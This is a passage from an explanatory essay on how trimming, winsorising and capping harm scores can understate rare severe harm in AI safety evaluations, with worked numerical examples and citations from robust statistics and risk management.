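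### The worst possible bias

All these losses depend on an assumed distribution, and an evaluator seldom knows the real one. In *Exact Bounds for the Bias of Trimmed Means*, Danielak and Rychlik (2003) give upper and lower limits on the bias that hold whatever the distribution's shape. The limits are sharp, meaning they cannot be tightened without further assumptions. Danielak and Rychlik express them in several units of spread, and the choice of unit matters a great deal for harm data.

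Goroncy and Rychlik (2006), in *How Deviant Can You Be?*, treat the same kind of question for a single fixed sample. It goes back to a 1968 paper in which the economist Paul Samuelson asked how far one observation can lie from the mean. The answer is √(n − 1) standard deviations in a sample of n. Applied to an upper trimmed mean that deletes k of n scores, their general bound becomes

largest possible drop = √(k / (n − k)) standard deviations

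This is about 0.10 standard deviations for a 1% trim and 0.23 for a 5% trim.

For the 1,000 episodes, the bound of about a tenth of a standard deviation doesn't narrow the possible effect of a 1% trim. The standard deviation is 3.22, almost twenty times the mean harm of 0.165, so the bound is 0.324, about double the mean. Since harm scores are never negative, trimming the top can't lower the mean by more than 0.165 anyway.

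A drop of this size occurs when the k deleted episodes all have the same high score and the remaining episodes all have the same low score. Yes/no harm scores fit this pattern when the number of harmful episodes equals the number deleted. A 1% trim therefore causes the largest drop, measured in standard deviations, when the harm rate is 1%, which is also the highest rate that the trim reduces to zero.

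The average distance from the mean, 0.320 in the 1,000 episodes, is a more useful unit here. Distances above the mean add up to the same total as distances below it, so the deleted episodes can account for at most half of the overall distance. That limits the drop to 0.320 / (2 × 0.99), or 0.162, which is 98% of mean harm; the actual drop was 0.145. This bound also holds for a Pareto tail with a = 1.5, whose theoretical standard deviation is infinite. But an evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the tail can conclude only that trimming could remove almost the entire figure.

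Upper winsorising has the same worst case as upper trimming in a fixed sample. If all the remaining episodes share one low score, that score also replaces the extreme ones, and both methods give the same result. Bieniek (2016), in *Comparison of the bias of trimmed and Winsorized means*, compared worst-case bounds for the two-sided versions and concluded that winsorised means are better when nothing is known about the distribution. Winsorising also came closer for the 1,000 episodes, giving 0.030 where trimming gave 0.020, but both are far below the true figure of 0.165.

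### How trimming can reverse a comparison

Evaluators often care more about which of two models is safer than about the level of a harm figure. Trimming would not change the ranking if it lowered every model's figure by the same percentage. This happens when the severity distributions have the same shape and differ only in scale, for example when every harm from one model is twice as bad as the corresponding harm from the other.

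Trimming or winsorising can change how two models rank when their harm severities are distributed differently. Suppose model A causes mild harm, with a severity of 1, in 100 of its 1,000 episodes and no harm in the rest, while model B produced the 1,000 episodes in the earlier example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes at severity 1 / 10 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 4 / 1 |
| Mean harm | 0.100 | 0.165 |
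| Mean after trimming 1% | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| Mean after winsorising 1% | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| Rate of severity 10 or more | 0% | 0.5% |
| The same rate after either method | 0% | 0% |

B's mean harm is 65% higher than A's, but after a 1% trim it appears to be less than a quarter of A's. Trimming reverses the order of two models when the extra amount it removes from the more harmful model's mean is larger than the true gap between the means. Here the gap is 0.065, while trimming removes 0.145 from B and only 0.009 from A, a difference of 0.136.

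The untrimmed ranking rests on one episode, which is a fair objection to it. If the shares in the table are the true ones, a little over a third of new samples of 1,000 would put B below A even without trimming, mostly because they contain no episode of severity 100. More testing largely fixes this for the ordinary mean, which gets the order wrong only about 1% of the time with 10,000 episodes per model. The trimmed mean still gets it wrong almost every time, and larger samples make the wrong order look more certain.

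This pattern of failures is plausible. In Wang's study of factual errors, DeepSeek-V3.2 erred as often as Ministral-14B but more severely, so trimming the most severe errors would tend to favour DeepSeek-V3.2.

Applying one cap to both models can also distort the comparison between them. Suppose both have exponential severities and B's mean is three times A's. If the evaluator caps the top 5% of each model's episodes separately, both means fall by 5% and the ratio stays at 3. If the evaluator caps the top 5% of the pooled episodes, nearly all the capped episodes are B's. B's mean falls by 9.9%, A's by 0.1%, and the ratio drops to 2.7. Chao and colleagues prove a related result for studies that compare the change in one group with the change in another. Pooled cutoffs can distort that comparison even when every group's data are symmetric, because groups with different means lose different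 amounts.

Their real example concerns complaints against investment advisers in the United States, which are also a record of occasional harm. In 2012 a reform moved midsize advisory firms from federal to state oversight. Charoenwong and colleagues asked in 2019 whether complaints then rose more at those firms than at firms that stayed under federal oversight. Chao and colleagues reran the comparison on 35,629 yearly records:

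| Treatment of extreme values | Extra complaints per 100 representatives | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Shared cutoffs, 1st and 99th percentiles | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| Separate cutoffs for each group and period | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.060 |

Winsorising cut the estimated effect by about 60% with shared cutoffs and 66% with separate ones. It cut the standard error even more, so the estimate with shared cutoffs is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the larger raw estimate is not. The raw estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could easily be 0.05, or zero, and Chao and colleagues say they can't tell from the comparison which figure is closest to the truth. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of cutoff. The original paper described winsorising at 1%, but its published code put the upper cutoff at the 98th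 percentile instead of the 99th. The 98th percentile gives an estimate of 0.028, about half the estimate at the 99th.

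## Why trim skewed data at all, and how lightly?

Statisticians trim skewed data, even though this biases the result, because the ordinary mean can also be far from the truth. The ordinary mean is right on average over many samples, but an evaluator usually has only one, so a small, consistent bias can be better than the risk of a large error. This argument supports changing a handful of scores per sample, but rarely 1% or 5% of them.

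### How unreliable the ordinary mean can be

Pederson studied the problem in *Mean Estimation in Highly Skewed Samples* at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where physicists wanted the total energy of many simulated neutrons. That requires the mean, as measuring harm does. Pederson drew 800 samples of each size from a very skewed distribution and calculated a standard 95% confidence limit from each sample. With 1,000 values per sample, the limits were correct only 59% of the time. This rose to 82% with 10,000 values and 93% with 50,000.

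Most of the intervals that missed the true mean were too low. A sample with too few of the rare large values has a low mean and a low standard deviation, so its interval is narrow when the estimate is least accurate.

The invented set of 1,000 episodes has the same weakness. If its share of episodes at each severity is the true one, the scores have a variance of 10.4, and the mean of a new sample of 1,000 has a variance of 0.0104. The typical error of that mean (the square root of its mean squared error) is 0.102, which is large next to the true mean harm of 0.165. About 96% of the variance comes from chance variation in the number of severity-100 episodes.

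### A cap fixed in advance

Dalén's *Practical estimators of a population total* (1987) recounts that D. T. Searls studied the capped mean in the 1960s as a way to handle values that are very large but correct, with the cap c fixed in advance. L. R. Ernst proved in 1980 that, under certain conditions, this estimator has the lowest mean squared error among several classes of estimators that adjust large values.

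With X for an episode's severity and n for the number of episodes, the capped mean has

mean squared error = Var(min(X, c)) / n + (E[(X − c)+])²

Raising the cap increases the first term, the variance, and reduces the second, the squared bias. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best cap:

c − E[min(X, c)] = n · E[(X − c)+]

The right-hand side is the total severity the cap is expected to remove from the whole sample. At the best cap, this total equals the distance between the cap and the capped mean. For the 1,000 episodes, the best cap is 50. A typical sample has one episode above the cap, which exceeds it by 50 points, and the cap is about 50 points above the capped mean.

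| Method | Average result | Typical error, 1,000 episodes | Typical error, 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.165 | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| Cap at 91 | 0.156 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Cap at 50 | 0.115 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| Cap at 10 | 0.075 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Trim the top 1% | 0.020 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

With 1,000 episodes, a cap of 50 almost halves the mean squared error, although it understates mean harm by 30% on average. Even a cap of 10 gives a slightly lower error than no cap, despite understating mean harm by 55%. Trimming the top 1% gives a higher error than leaving the data untreated.

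With 10,000 episodes, the best cap rises to 91 and hardly improves on the ordinary mean, while a cap of 50 is clearly worse than none. More data reduces the variance but not the bias from a fixed cap, so a cap that makes a small evaluation more accurate can make a large one less accurate.

In *On Searls’ winsorized mean for skewed populations*, Hurtubise and Rivest found that for most skewed distributions, the best cap changes about one value per sample on average. The equation for the best cap suggests why. In a Pareto distribution with a = 2, values above a cap exceed it by an average amount equal to the cap, so the equation holds when slightly fewer than one value per sample is above the cap on average. One value is 1% of a sample of 100 and 0.01% of a sample of 10,000.

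The best cap therefore rises with the sample size, n. *Semiparametric Exponential Families for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2013) shows that the best threshold grows as a power of n. For a Pareto tail with index a between 1 and 2, the equation above gives a power of 1/a. If a is 1.5, having eight times as many episodes makes the best cap four times as high and halves the typical error. The ordinary mean has infinite mean squared error for such a tail, so the case for capping is very strong if severity has no upper limit.

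Dalén tested capping on four artificial populations with different degrees of skew. A well-chosen cap reduced the error in every case, most of all with small samples and strong skew. A cap two or three times higher or lower than the best one often did about as well, but a very bad choice could be worse than no cap, especially with large samples.

### Replacing only the largest score

An evaluator who can't choose a cap in advance can replace the largest score with the second largest. Fuller (1991), in *Simple Estimators for the Mean of Skewed Populations*, proved that this "once-winsorised" mean is better than the ordinary mean when the upper tail follows a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter greater than one. Fuller defines the shape so that one gives the exponential distribution and higher values give heavier tails. Many textbooks use the reciprocal, so in their terms the shape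 must be less than one.

For a sample from an exponential distribution, lowering the largest value to the second-largest leaves the mean squared error of the sample mean unchanged. The gap between these two values is independent of the other values, and its average and standard deviation both equal θ, the mean of the distribution. Removing the gap therefore lowers the variance of the mean of n values by θ²/n² and adds a squared bias of θ²/n². With a heavier tail, the gap varies more relative to its average, so removing it reduces the error.

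Replacing more than one value costs more. For exponential scores, winsorising the k largest multiplies the mean squared error of the ordinary mean by

1 + k(k − 1)/n

With 1,000 scores, the error factor is 1 for one replacement, 1.09 for ten and 3.45 for fifty. Replacing 5% of the scores therefore more than triples the error in a distribution that is already quite skewed.

A percentile calculated from the sample varies from one sample to the next, which limits how much winsorising lowers the variance. The variance formula of Chao and colleagues has an extra term for this. For exponential scores, a fixed cap at the true 95th percentile lowers the variance by 30%, while winsorising the top 5% of each sample lowers it by only 5%.

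Replacing the largest score in the 1,000 episodes changes the 100 to 10 and gives a mean of 0.075. Fuller's result doesn't clearly justify this, even though the scores are extremely skewed, because his Weibull tail has no maximum and many severity scales do. If 100 is the highest possible score and a sample has two episodes at 100, they tie for largest, so replacing the largest score changes nothing.

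About 37% of new samples would contain one severity-100 episode. Their ordinary means would be close to the true value of 0.165, and replacing the largest score would lower them to about 0.075. Another 26% would contain two or more such episodes, and replacing the largest score would leave their overestimates of 0.265 or higher unchanged. Over repeated samples, the once-winsorised mean has a mean squared error about 29% higher than that of the ordinary mean. A fixed cap of 10 also gives 0.075 for the original sample, but it does better over repeated samples because it lowers those overestimates too.

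### When the trade is worthwhile

Capping works well when samples are small, the values are correct but very uneven, and the user needs a single figure that is usually close to the true value. Business surveys often meet these conditions. *A comparison of two robust estimation methods for business surveys* (2016) found that two methods of limiting large values considerably improved estimates of levels and changes over time. How the limits were set mattered more than which method was used.

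Capping can also help online experiments, even those with very large samples. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) compared cutoffs in experiments of different sizes, from 1 million to 20 million. The error rose steeply as the cutoff approached the 100th percentile, where nothing is capped. The best cutoff was at a higher percentile in larger experiments, as Searls's method predicts.

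Bias may not matter if the only purpose is to find the better of two options. Liu and Roberts (2026), in *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, study algorithms that search for the best design using noisy simulations. They allow an estimator to estimate something other than the true value, provided that it ranks every pair of designs in the same order as their true values do. Trimming harm scores can violate this condition by reversing the order of two models.

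Capping can also increase the error when someone combines many results. Suppose ten teams each run 1,000 episodes of the same model, cap the scores at 50 and publish the mean. Judged by mean squared error, the cap is a good choice for each team. But the average of their ten figures has a typical error of 0.053, compared with 0.032 if none of them had used a cap, because averaging reduces the random errors but not the bias they share.

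Choosing the cap is harder than it looks from the formula, because the cap depends on the share and size of the extreme values, which a small sample measures worst. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) points out the same circularity in a related method, which would need an estimate of the standard deviation when even the mean is hard to estimate.

Survey offices can avoid this problem by using earlier surveys. For Sweden's survey of trade in services, Dalén found that error estimates differed greatly between single years, so he averaged the results from 1980 to 1984. He assumed that the distribution was similar each year and advised checking this regularly. An AI evaluator could set a cap from tests of earlier models, but a new model may have new kinds of severe failure, and the old cap would hide part of that change.

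### How many values the modern theory trims

Newer theory asks how to keep the chance of a large error very small, instead of minimising the average squared error. For data with a finite variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ordinary mean is within

σ / √(nδ)

of the true mean. Here δ is the chance of failure that the user will accept. Reducing it from 1% to one in a million makes the bound 100 times as wide. With data that follow a bell curve, the error grows far more slowly, roughly with √log(1/δ). Statisticians call an estimator sub-Gaussian if it achieves this slower growth for any distribution with a finite variance.

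Oliveira and colleagues proved in 2025 that the trimmed mean is sub-Gaussian. Take n independent values from one distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ², and any x with 0 < x ≤ √(n/(√2 + 1)² − 2). Delete the k = ⌈x²/2⌉ smallest and the k largest values, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then

P( |trimmed mean − μ| > (3√2 + 8 + (4 + 4√2)x) · σ/√n ) ≤ 4·exp(−x²/2)

For a failure chance of δ, we define x = √(2 log(4/δ)), where log is the natural logarithm. The number of values to delete at each end is ⌈log(4/δ)⌉, regardless of sample size. The bounds below are in units of σ/√n.

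| Accepted chance of failure | Values deleted at each end | Bound for the trimmed mean | Chebyshev bound for the ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 41 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 6 | 46 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 52 | 32 |
| One in a million | 16 | 65 | 1,000 |

With these constants, the trimmed mean has the better guarantee only when the accepted chance of failure is below about 1 in 3,000. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) uses a simpler version of the result, which deletes about log(16/δ) values at each end and gives a bound of 7σ√(log(16/δ)/n). At a 1% chance of failure, this bound is 19 units, still looser than Chebyshev's 10.

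Proven bounds are often pessimistic. Under stronger assumptions, Oliveira and colleagues reduce theirs to (1 + x)σ/√n, or about 4.5 units at the 1% level. *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces* (2025) describes the benefit as being about as accurate on heavy-tailed or corrupted data as the ordinary mean is on bell-curve data.

The guarantee holds for skewed data because so few values are deleted. Deleting the k largest of n values can lower the mean by at most √(k/(n − k)) standard deviations. With six deletions, that limit is 0.078 for 1,000 values and 0.0024 for a million. It shrinks as fast as the random error does, whereas the limit for a fixed 5% trim stays at 0.23 no matter how many values there are.

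Common trimming percentages are far larger than the theory requires. Deleting 5% of 1,000 episodes at each end removes 50 from each, which in the theorem corresponds to a failure chance of about one in 10²¹. The interquartile mean deletes 25% at each end, but the theorem's condition on x limits deletions to about 8.6% per end, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Oliveira and colleagues also trimmed lightly in their own experiments, removing six values from each end of samples of 1,000. The trimmed mean stayed close to the true value when rare extremes pulled the ordinary mean far from it. But all the test distributions were symmetric, so the experiments give little evidence of how well trimming works on skewed harm scores.

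### The guarantee when harm is rare

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 episodes, scores each one as harmful or harmless, and the true harm rate is 0.05%. On average, five episodes will be harmful. At the 1% level, the theorem calls for deleting six episodes from each end, so the trimmed rate is zero whenever the sample contains six or fewer harmful episodes. This happens in about 76% of samples.

The guarantee allows these estimates of zero. The standard deviation of the scores is about √0.0005, or 0.022, so the error bound is 46 × 0.022/100, or about one percentage point, which is 20 times the harm rate. The simpler version gives a bound of 0.43 points, more than eight times the rate. An estimate of zero is off by 0.05 points, so it satisfies both bounds.

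For any rare yes/no harm with rate p, σ is close to √p. If the bound is B units of σ/√n, then

bound / harm rate ≈ B / √(np)

where np is the expected number of harmful episodes. For the bound to be smaller than the harm rate, np must exceed B². With B at 46, that takes about 2,100 harmful episodes, or 4.2 million episodes at this harm rate. The simpler version requires about 720,000 episodes.

Better constants would not solve the problem. Oliveira and colleagues cite a proof that no sub-Gaussian estimator can have a coefficient on x below 1. Even if the bound were just xσ/√n, it would exceed the harm rate until the evaluator had run about 24,000 episodes.

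Light trimming does have one large advantage over trimming a fixed share, which is that its bias disappears as the sample grows:

| Episodes | Expected harmful episodes | Rate after deleting 6 at each end | Rate after deleting 5% at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | usually 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 50 | about 0.044% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | about 0.049% | 0% |

Yes/no harm scores don't need trimming, because the highest possible score is 1 and no single episode can distort the mean by more than 1/n. Liu and Roberts note that the ordinary mean already has sub-Gaussian accuracy when the noise is well behaved, as it is for any bounded score. In this example, the untrimmed harm rate is within 0.06 percentage points of the true rate in more than 99% of samples.

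Liu and Roberts also consider simulations that return either the correct value or one fixed wrong value. They prove that if the share trimmed at each end exceeds the failure rate, the trimmed mean is exactly right with high probability. The same theorem applies to yes/no harm scores, with harmful episodes in place of failed runs. It implies that if a model has a 1% harm rate, trimming 5% at each end of 1,000 episodes has at least a 96% chance of producing a reported harm rate of exactly zero.

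### When understating harm costs more

Mean squared error penalizes an estimate that is 0.1 too low as much as one that is 0.1 too high. This is reasonable for a trade statistic. For a safety figure, overstating harm may delay a useful model or waste money on extra safeguards, while understating it may lead a company to release a model that injures people.

Splitting the mean squared error for 1,000 episodes into two parts shows where the benefit of capping comes from:

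| Method | From estimates that are too low | From estimates that are too high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.0039 | 0.0065 | 0.0104 |
| Cap at 50 | 0.0049 | 0.0005 | 0.0054 |
| Cap at 10 | 0.0086 | almost 0 | 0.0086 |

A cap of 50 removes nearly all the error from overstatement but increases the error from understatement by about a quarter. It doesn't help with the 37% of samples that contain no severity-100 episode, where the ordinary mean is already far too low.

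If the evaluator multiplies every squared understatement by a weight w, the ordinary mean is better than the cap of 10 once w exceeds about 1.4, and better than the cap of 50 once w exceeds about 6. An evaluator who considers an understatement ten times as bad as an equal overstatement should therefore use neither cap, even with only 1,000 episodes.

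## Can an estimator ignore corrupted episodes and still register rare harm?

No estimator can reliably do both from the scores alone. When a small share of records may be wrong, a harmless model scored by a faulty judge can produce exactly the same scores as a model that occasionally causes severe harm. This limit applies to trimming, capping and any other calculation on the scores.

### Two worlds with the same scores

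Two hypothetical worlds differ in whether the recorded harm is real. In the false-alarm world, the model never causes harm, but the judge mistakenly assigns severity h to a random share ε of the transcripts. In the real-harm world, the judge makes no mistakes, and the model causes harm of severity h with probability ε in each episode. The true mean harm is 0 in the false-alarm world and εh in the real-harm world.

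In both worlds, each recorded score is h with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so any set of scores is equally likely in either. Call the estimator's result T. Whatever T is, its distances from the two true values add up to at least the gap between them:

|T − 0| + |T − εh| ≥ εh

At least one of these errors is therefore εh/2 or more. The same is true of the errors averaged over repeated samples, so every estimator has an average error of at least εh/2 in one of the two worlds. Running more episodes doesn't help, because it gives a more precise estimate of how often the score h appears without showing whether harm or corruption produced it.

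In the earlier set of 1,000 episodes, mean harm is 0.165 if the single score of 100 is real and 0.065 if it is false. An estimator gives the same result in both cases, so the choice of estimator can only determine in which case the result is wrong.

| Method | Result | Error if the score is false | Error if the score is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.165 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Cap at 50 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
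| Delete the top score | 0.065 | 0 | 0.100 |

Capping at 50 gives the smallest worst-case error, but it is certain to be wrong.

The same reasoning gives a range for the harm rate. If the judge may have wrongly marked a random share ε of the records as harmful, an observed harm rate r could come from a true rate as low as

(r − ε) / (1 − ε)

or 0 if r is below ε. This is also the formula for the harm rate after trimming a share ε from the top. A trimmed harm rate is therefore the most favourable reading of the data, and it is correct only if there were as many false alarms as the trimming allows for.

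Judges can also miss harm. If ten of the 970 episodes with a score of 0 really had severity 100, mean harm would be 1.165, about seven times the recorded mean. Trimming the highest scores would move the estimate further from the truth.

### How the unavoidable error depends on the spread

Statisticians usually express this limit in terms of the standard deviation, σ. In the real-harm world, σ is h√(ε(1 − ε)), or about h√ε when ε is small. Substituting h ≈ σ/√ε gives

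εh/2 ≈ σ√ε/2

For a fixed σ, the severity h can be larger when ε is smaller, so a limit on the variance still allows extremely severe harm if it is rare enough.

Minsker (2018), in *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators*, proves a general version of this bound. If a share ε of the data comes from an arbitrary source, then for any estimator there is a distribution with variance at most 1 for which, with at least a fixed probability, the error is at least a constant times √ε. The proof also uses two worlds. In one, the rare true values are at +1/√ε and the false ones at −1/√ε, and in the other the signs are reversed. The mixed data have the same distribution in both worlds, but the true means differ by 2√ε/(1 − ε).

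A stricter limit on extreme values makes the bound smaller. If the evaluator can also limit the third moment (the average cubed distance from the mean), Minsker's bound falls from the order of √ε to the order of ε^(2/3). At ε = 1%, that is from 0.10 to about 0.05, before multiplying by the constants.

De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, describe how the best achievable error changes with the sample size n. For distributions with finite variance, it is proportional to

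σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't. With 1% contamination and a 1% chance of failure, the second term is the larger one after about 530 episodes.

Oliveira and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean achieves this best possible order of error, but the evaluator has to know ε in advance. In their theorem, the trimmed mean deletes ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/δ)⌉ values at each end, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,000 episodes, with ε and δ both at 1%, that is 10 + 6 = 16 values at each end.

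Deleting 16 values at each end of the 1,000 scores leaves 14 harmful episodes of severity 1 and a mean of 0.014. If all the records were correct, this mean would be 0.151 too low. For ε = 1% and the set's standard deviation of 3.22, the two-worlds bound is 0.16, so no estimator can rule out an error this large. An estimator can be "optimal", in the sense that no other estimator has a much better worst case, and still fail to register rare harm.

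### Why symmetric data are easier

If the evaluator knows that the true scores are symmetric around their mean, the two-worlds argument no longer works. A symmetric distribution with rare values far above the mean must have equally rare values far below it, so extremes on only one side must be errors. The evaluator can then estimate the mean from the middle of the data.

The median of a bell curve shows how much this helps. If a share ε of the records have false, very high scores, the median of the contaminated data is slightly above the true median, by an amount roughly proportional to ε. The table compares this shift with the two-worlds bound, in units of σ.

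| Contamination | Shift in the median, bell curve | Two-worlds bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| 0.1% | 0.0013 | 0.016 |
| 0.01% | 0.00013 | 0.005 |

Heavy tails alone don't cause the problem. *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions* (2023) shows that an estimator can locate the centre of many symmetric distributions about as accurately as it can for a bell curve, with an error of order ε√log(1/ε). One of these distributions is the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

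If more than half of the harm scores are 0, assuming that their distribution is symmetric means assuming that the model never causes harm. The centre of the distribution would have to be 0, and since no score can be negative, symmetry would rule out positive scores too.

The errors may also be lopsided, because a judge that misreads a harmless transcript can only raise its harm score. Peter Huber's original contamination model of 1964 used symmetric distributions for the errors, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) points out that if the goal is to estimate the original centre, the model makes sense only when the errors are symmetric.

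More sophisticated estimators have the same difficulty. The median-of-means estimator splits the data into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. If an evaluator splits the 1,000 episodes into 25 groups of 40, at most five groups contain an episode of severity 10 or more. The median group usually has a single episode of severity 1, so the estimate is 1/40, or 0.025. De Juan and Mazuelas explain that each group's average is an unbiased estimate of the mean, but the median of those averages is biased when the data are asymmetric.

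### Why an upper limit on mean harm needs a limit on severity

Even if every record is correct, the scores alone can't show that mean harm is below a given level. This follows from a general theorem that Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*.

Suppose a procedure calculates an upper limit on mean harm from the scores of 1,000 episodes, and its designer promises that, for every possible model, the limit will be at or above the true mean in 95% of samples. The procedure is used to evaluate model A. Model B behaves like A except that it causes a catastrophe in one episode in 100,000. About 99% of samples from B contain no catastrophe and look like samples from A.

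The catastrophe can have any severity, so B's true mean can exceed a billion. To be valid for B, the procedure must give an upper limit above a billion in at least 95% of B's samples, and so in almost 95% of A's. The same argument works for any other number, so the limit must be infinite in about 95% of A's samples, even if A is harmless.

Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, works through the formal consequences, which hold even if the evaluator decides when to stop testing based on the scores so far. They also affect single estimates, because no calculation from the data can give a reliable limit on an estimator's expected error. The evaluator needs a specific upper limit on the variance, since a variance known only to be finite could still be arbitrarily large.

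Lower limits are easier, because harm scores can't be negative. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study a test of whether the mean is at most some value m. For scores x₁ to xₙ, its p-value is

p(m) = min over t from 0 to 1 of ∏ 1 / (1 − t + t·xᵢ/m)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all n scores. Each factor 1 − t + t·xᵢ/m is the return on a bet that stakes a share t of the money on a high score. If the mean is at most m, such a bet makes no profit on average, so a large total gain is evidence that the mean is higher. Choosing the best stake after seeing the scores would normally invalidate such a test, but Zhu and Duchi prove that this one is valid at every sample size.

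For the 1,000 episodes, the test rejects every mean below about 0.047 at the 5% level, so 0.047 is a 95% lower limit. An evaluator can therefore set a lower limit on a model's average harm without knowing how severe harm can get, but needs a maximum severity to set an upper limit.

With a maximum H, the evaluator can apply the same test to the distances H − xᵢ, which also can't be negative. This gives an upper limit on mean harm. The scores are the same in every row of this table:

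| Highest possible severity | 95% upper limit on mean harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 30 |
| No maximum | None |

When the maximum severity is 1,000 or more, the upper limit depends mostly on harm that never occurred in the test. An event with a probability of about 0.3% per episode has a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 episodes, so the calculation has to allow for such an event at the maximum severity.

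*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise concludes that, without assumptions about the distribution, meaningful inference about a mean is possible only for bounded outcomes. For scores between 0 and 1, *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) studies an interval that is valid at every sample size and, in large samples, about as narrow as any such interval can be.

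A bounded scale limits only the score. If graders score everything from one death to a thousand deaths as 100, the upper limit of 0.64 applies to the mean score, and the mean number of deaths could be far higher. A limit on harm has to come from how people use the model. For example, if a payment system blocks any agent from spending more than $500 per task, then $500 is the maximum loss from unauthorised payments on each task.

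A maximum severity of H also limits the effect of false records: if a share ε of scores is wrong, the mean changes by at most εH. On a 0 to 100 scale, wrong scores in 1% of records can change the mean by up to 1 point, six times the mean harm in the example.

### Robustness in risk management

Banks and insurers have a similar problem, because their largest losses matter most and are the hardest to estimate. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006), in *Extremes and robustness*, argue that robust methods are useful even in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values. They see these methods as a way to find the records that most influence a result.

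Their robust estimators give less weight to records that don't fit the pattern of the majority under a chosen model. Such records needn't be the largest. In one simulation, 95% of the data came from a right-skewed distribution and 5% from a cluster of low values. The robust estimator gave less weight to the low cluster and left alone the large values that upper trimming would have deleted.

They also analysed fire insurance losses in Denmark from 1980 to 1990, fitting a tail to the 109 losses above 10 million kroner. The standard fit gave a tail index ξ of 0.50, and the robust fit gave 0.37 because it heavily downweighted some of the most extreme losses. Under the standard fit, losses above the threshold exceed it by an average of 14.0 million kroner, compared with 11.6 million under the robust fit. The difference is larger for the rarest losses, since the standard fit implies that one in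 a thousand of these large fires exceeds the threshold by more than about 430 million kroner, while the robust fit implies about 230 million.

Dell'Aquila and Embrechts say the analyst must use knowledge of the data to decide what to do about the downweighted losses, and must make that choice explicit. They don't conclude that the lower figures are right. In AI evaluations, downweighting works well for choosing which transcripts to read, but less well for deciding which scores to believe, because a new kind of severe failure may look nothing like most episodes.

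Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, found a more basic conflict. They compared two common risk measures using 1,000 simulated outcomes for a bank's portfolio. Value at risk at the 99% level, the loss that only 1% of outcomes exceed, was $8.9 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, was $9.3 million. But adding one very large loss can raise expected shortfall without limit, while its effect on value at risk is bounded.

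The robust measure is not subadditive, so the risk it gives for two portfolios together can be greater than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose two independent AI services each have a 0.6% chance per day of causing harm of severity 100. The 99th percentile of daily harm is 0 for each service. The chance that at least one causes harm is about 1.2%, so the 99th percentile for both together is 100, but a regulator who added the separate figures would get 0.

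Cont and colleagues studied measures that are weighted averages of the sorted losses. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weights never decrease as the losses get worse, and its usual estimate from past data is robust only if the most extreme losses have no weight. No such measure can meet both conditions. The ordinary mean weights every loss equally, so it is subadditive but not robust. Trimming it at both ends makes it robust, but it is then no longer subadditive.

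They mostly favour robustness because they consider an unstable estimate of little practical use. That preference is reasonable when a faulty price in a database could change a bank's capital requirement, but it is harder to defend for safety testing, where a single severe episode may be the most important result. They also suggest avoiding this trade-off by using risk measures that depend on more than the distribution of losses, as several exchanges already do when they decide how much collateral traders must provide.

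### Information that can separate errors from harm

The transcript of a severe episode is the most direct extra information an AI evaluation can use, because it can show whether the harm happened. One confirmed case is enough to rule out the possibility that the model never causes harm and all the severe episodes are false alarms.

Evaluators can also use information about each record's reliability. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) analyses data in which every record has its own known probability of being wrong. One simple method averages only the records whose probability is below a chosen threshold. Unlike trimming, this method excludes records based on their reliability, regardless of their scores.

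Suppose expert graders scored 800 of 1,000 episodes, with a 0.1% chance of error on each, and a weaker judge model scored the other 200, with a 5% chance of error on each. On a 0 to 100 scale, wrong scores could bias the average of all 1,000 by up to 1.08 points. Using only the experts' 800 scores reduces the maximum bias to 0.1 points but raises the variance by about a quarter.

Knowing the exact distribution of scores around their mean would also help. *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026) finds that this knowledge reduces the unavoidable error as much as symmetry does, because the difference between two independent values from the same distribution is always symmetric. But an evaluator testing a new model rarely knows that distribution, especially in the upper tail.

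Error probabilities are easier to obtain, for instance by having experts regrade a random sample of transcripts. But dropping unreliable records assumes that a record's reliability is unrelated to how much harm the episode caused. If judges are least reliable on complicated transcripts, and the worst failures happen in long, complicated episodes, dropping these records would also remove many of the severe episodes.

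## Can a simple formula correct the bias?

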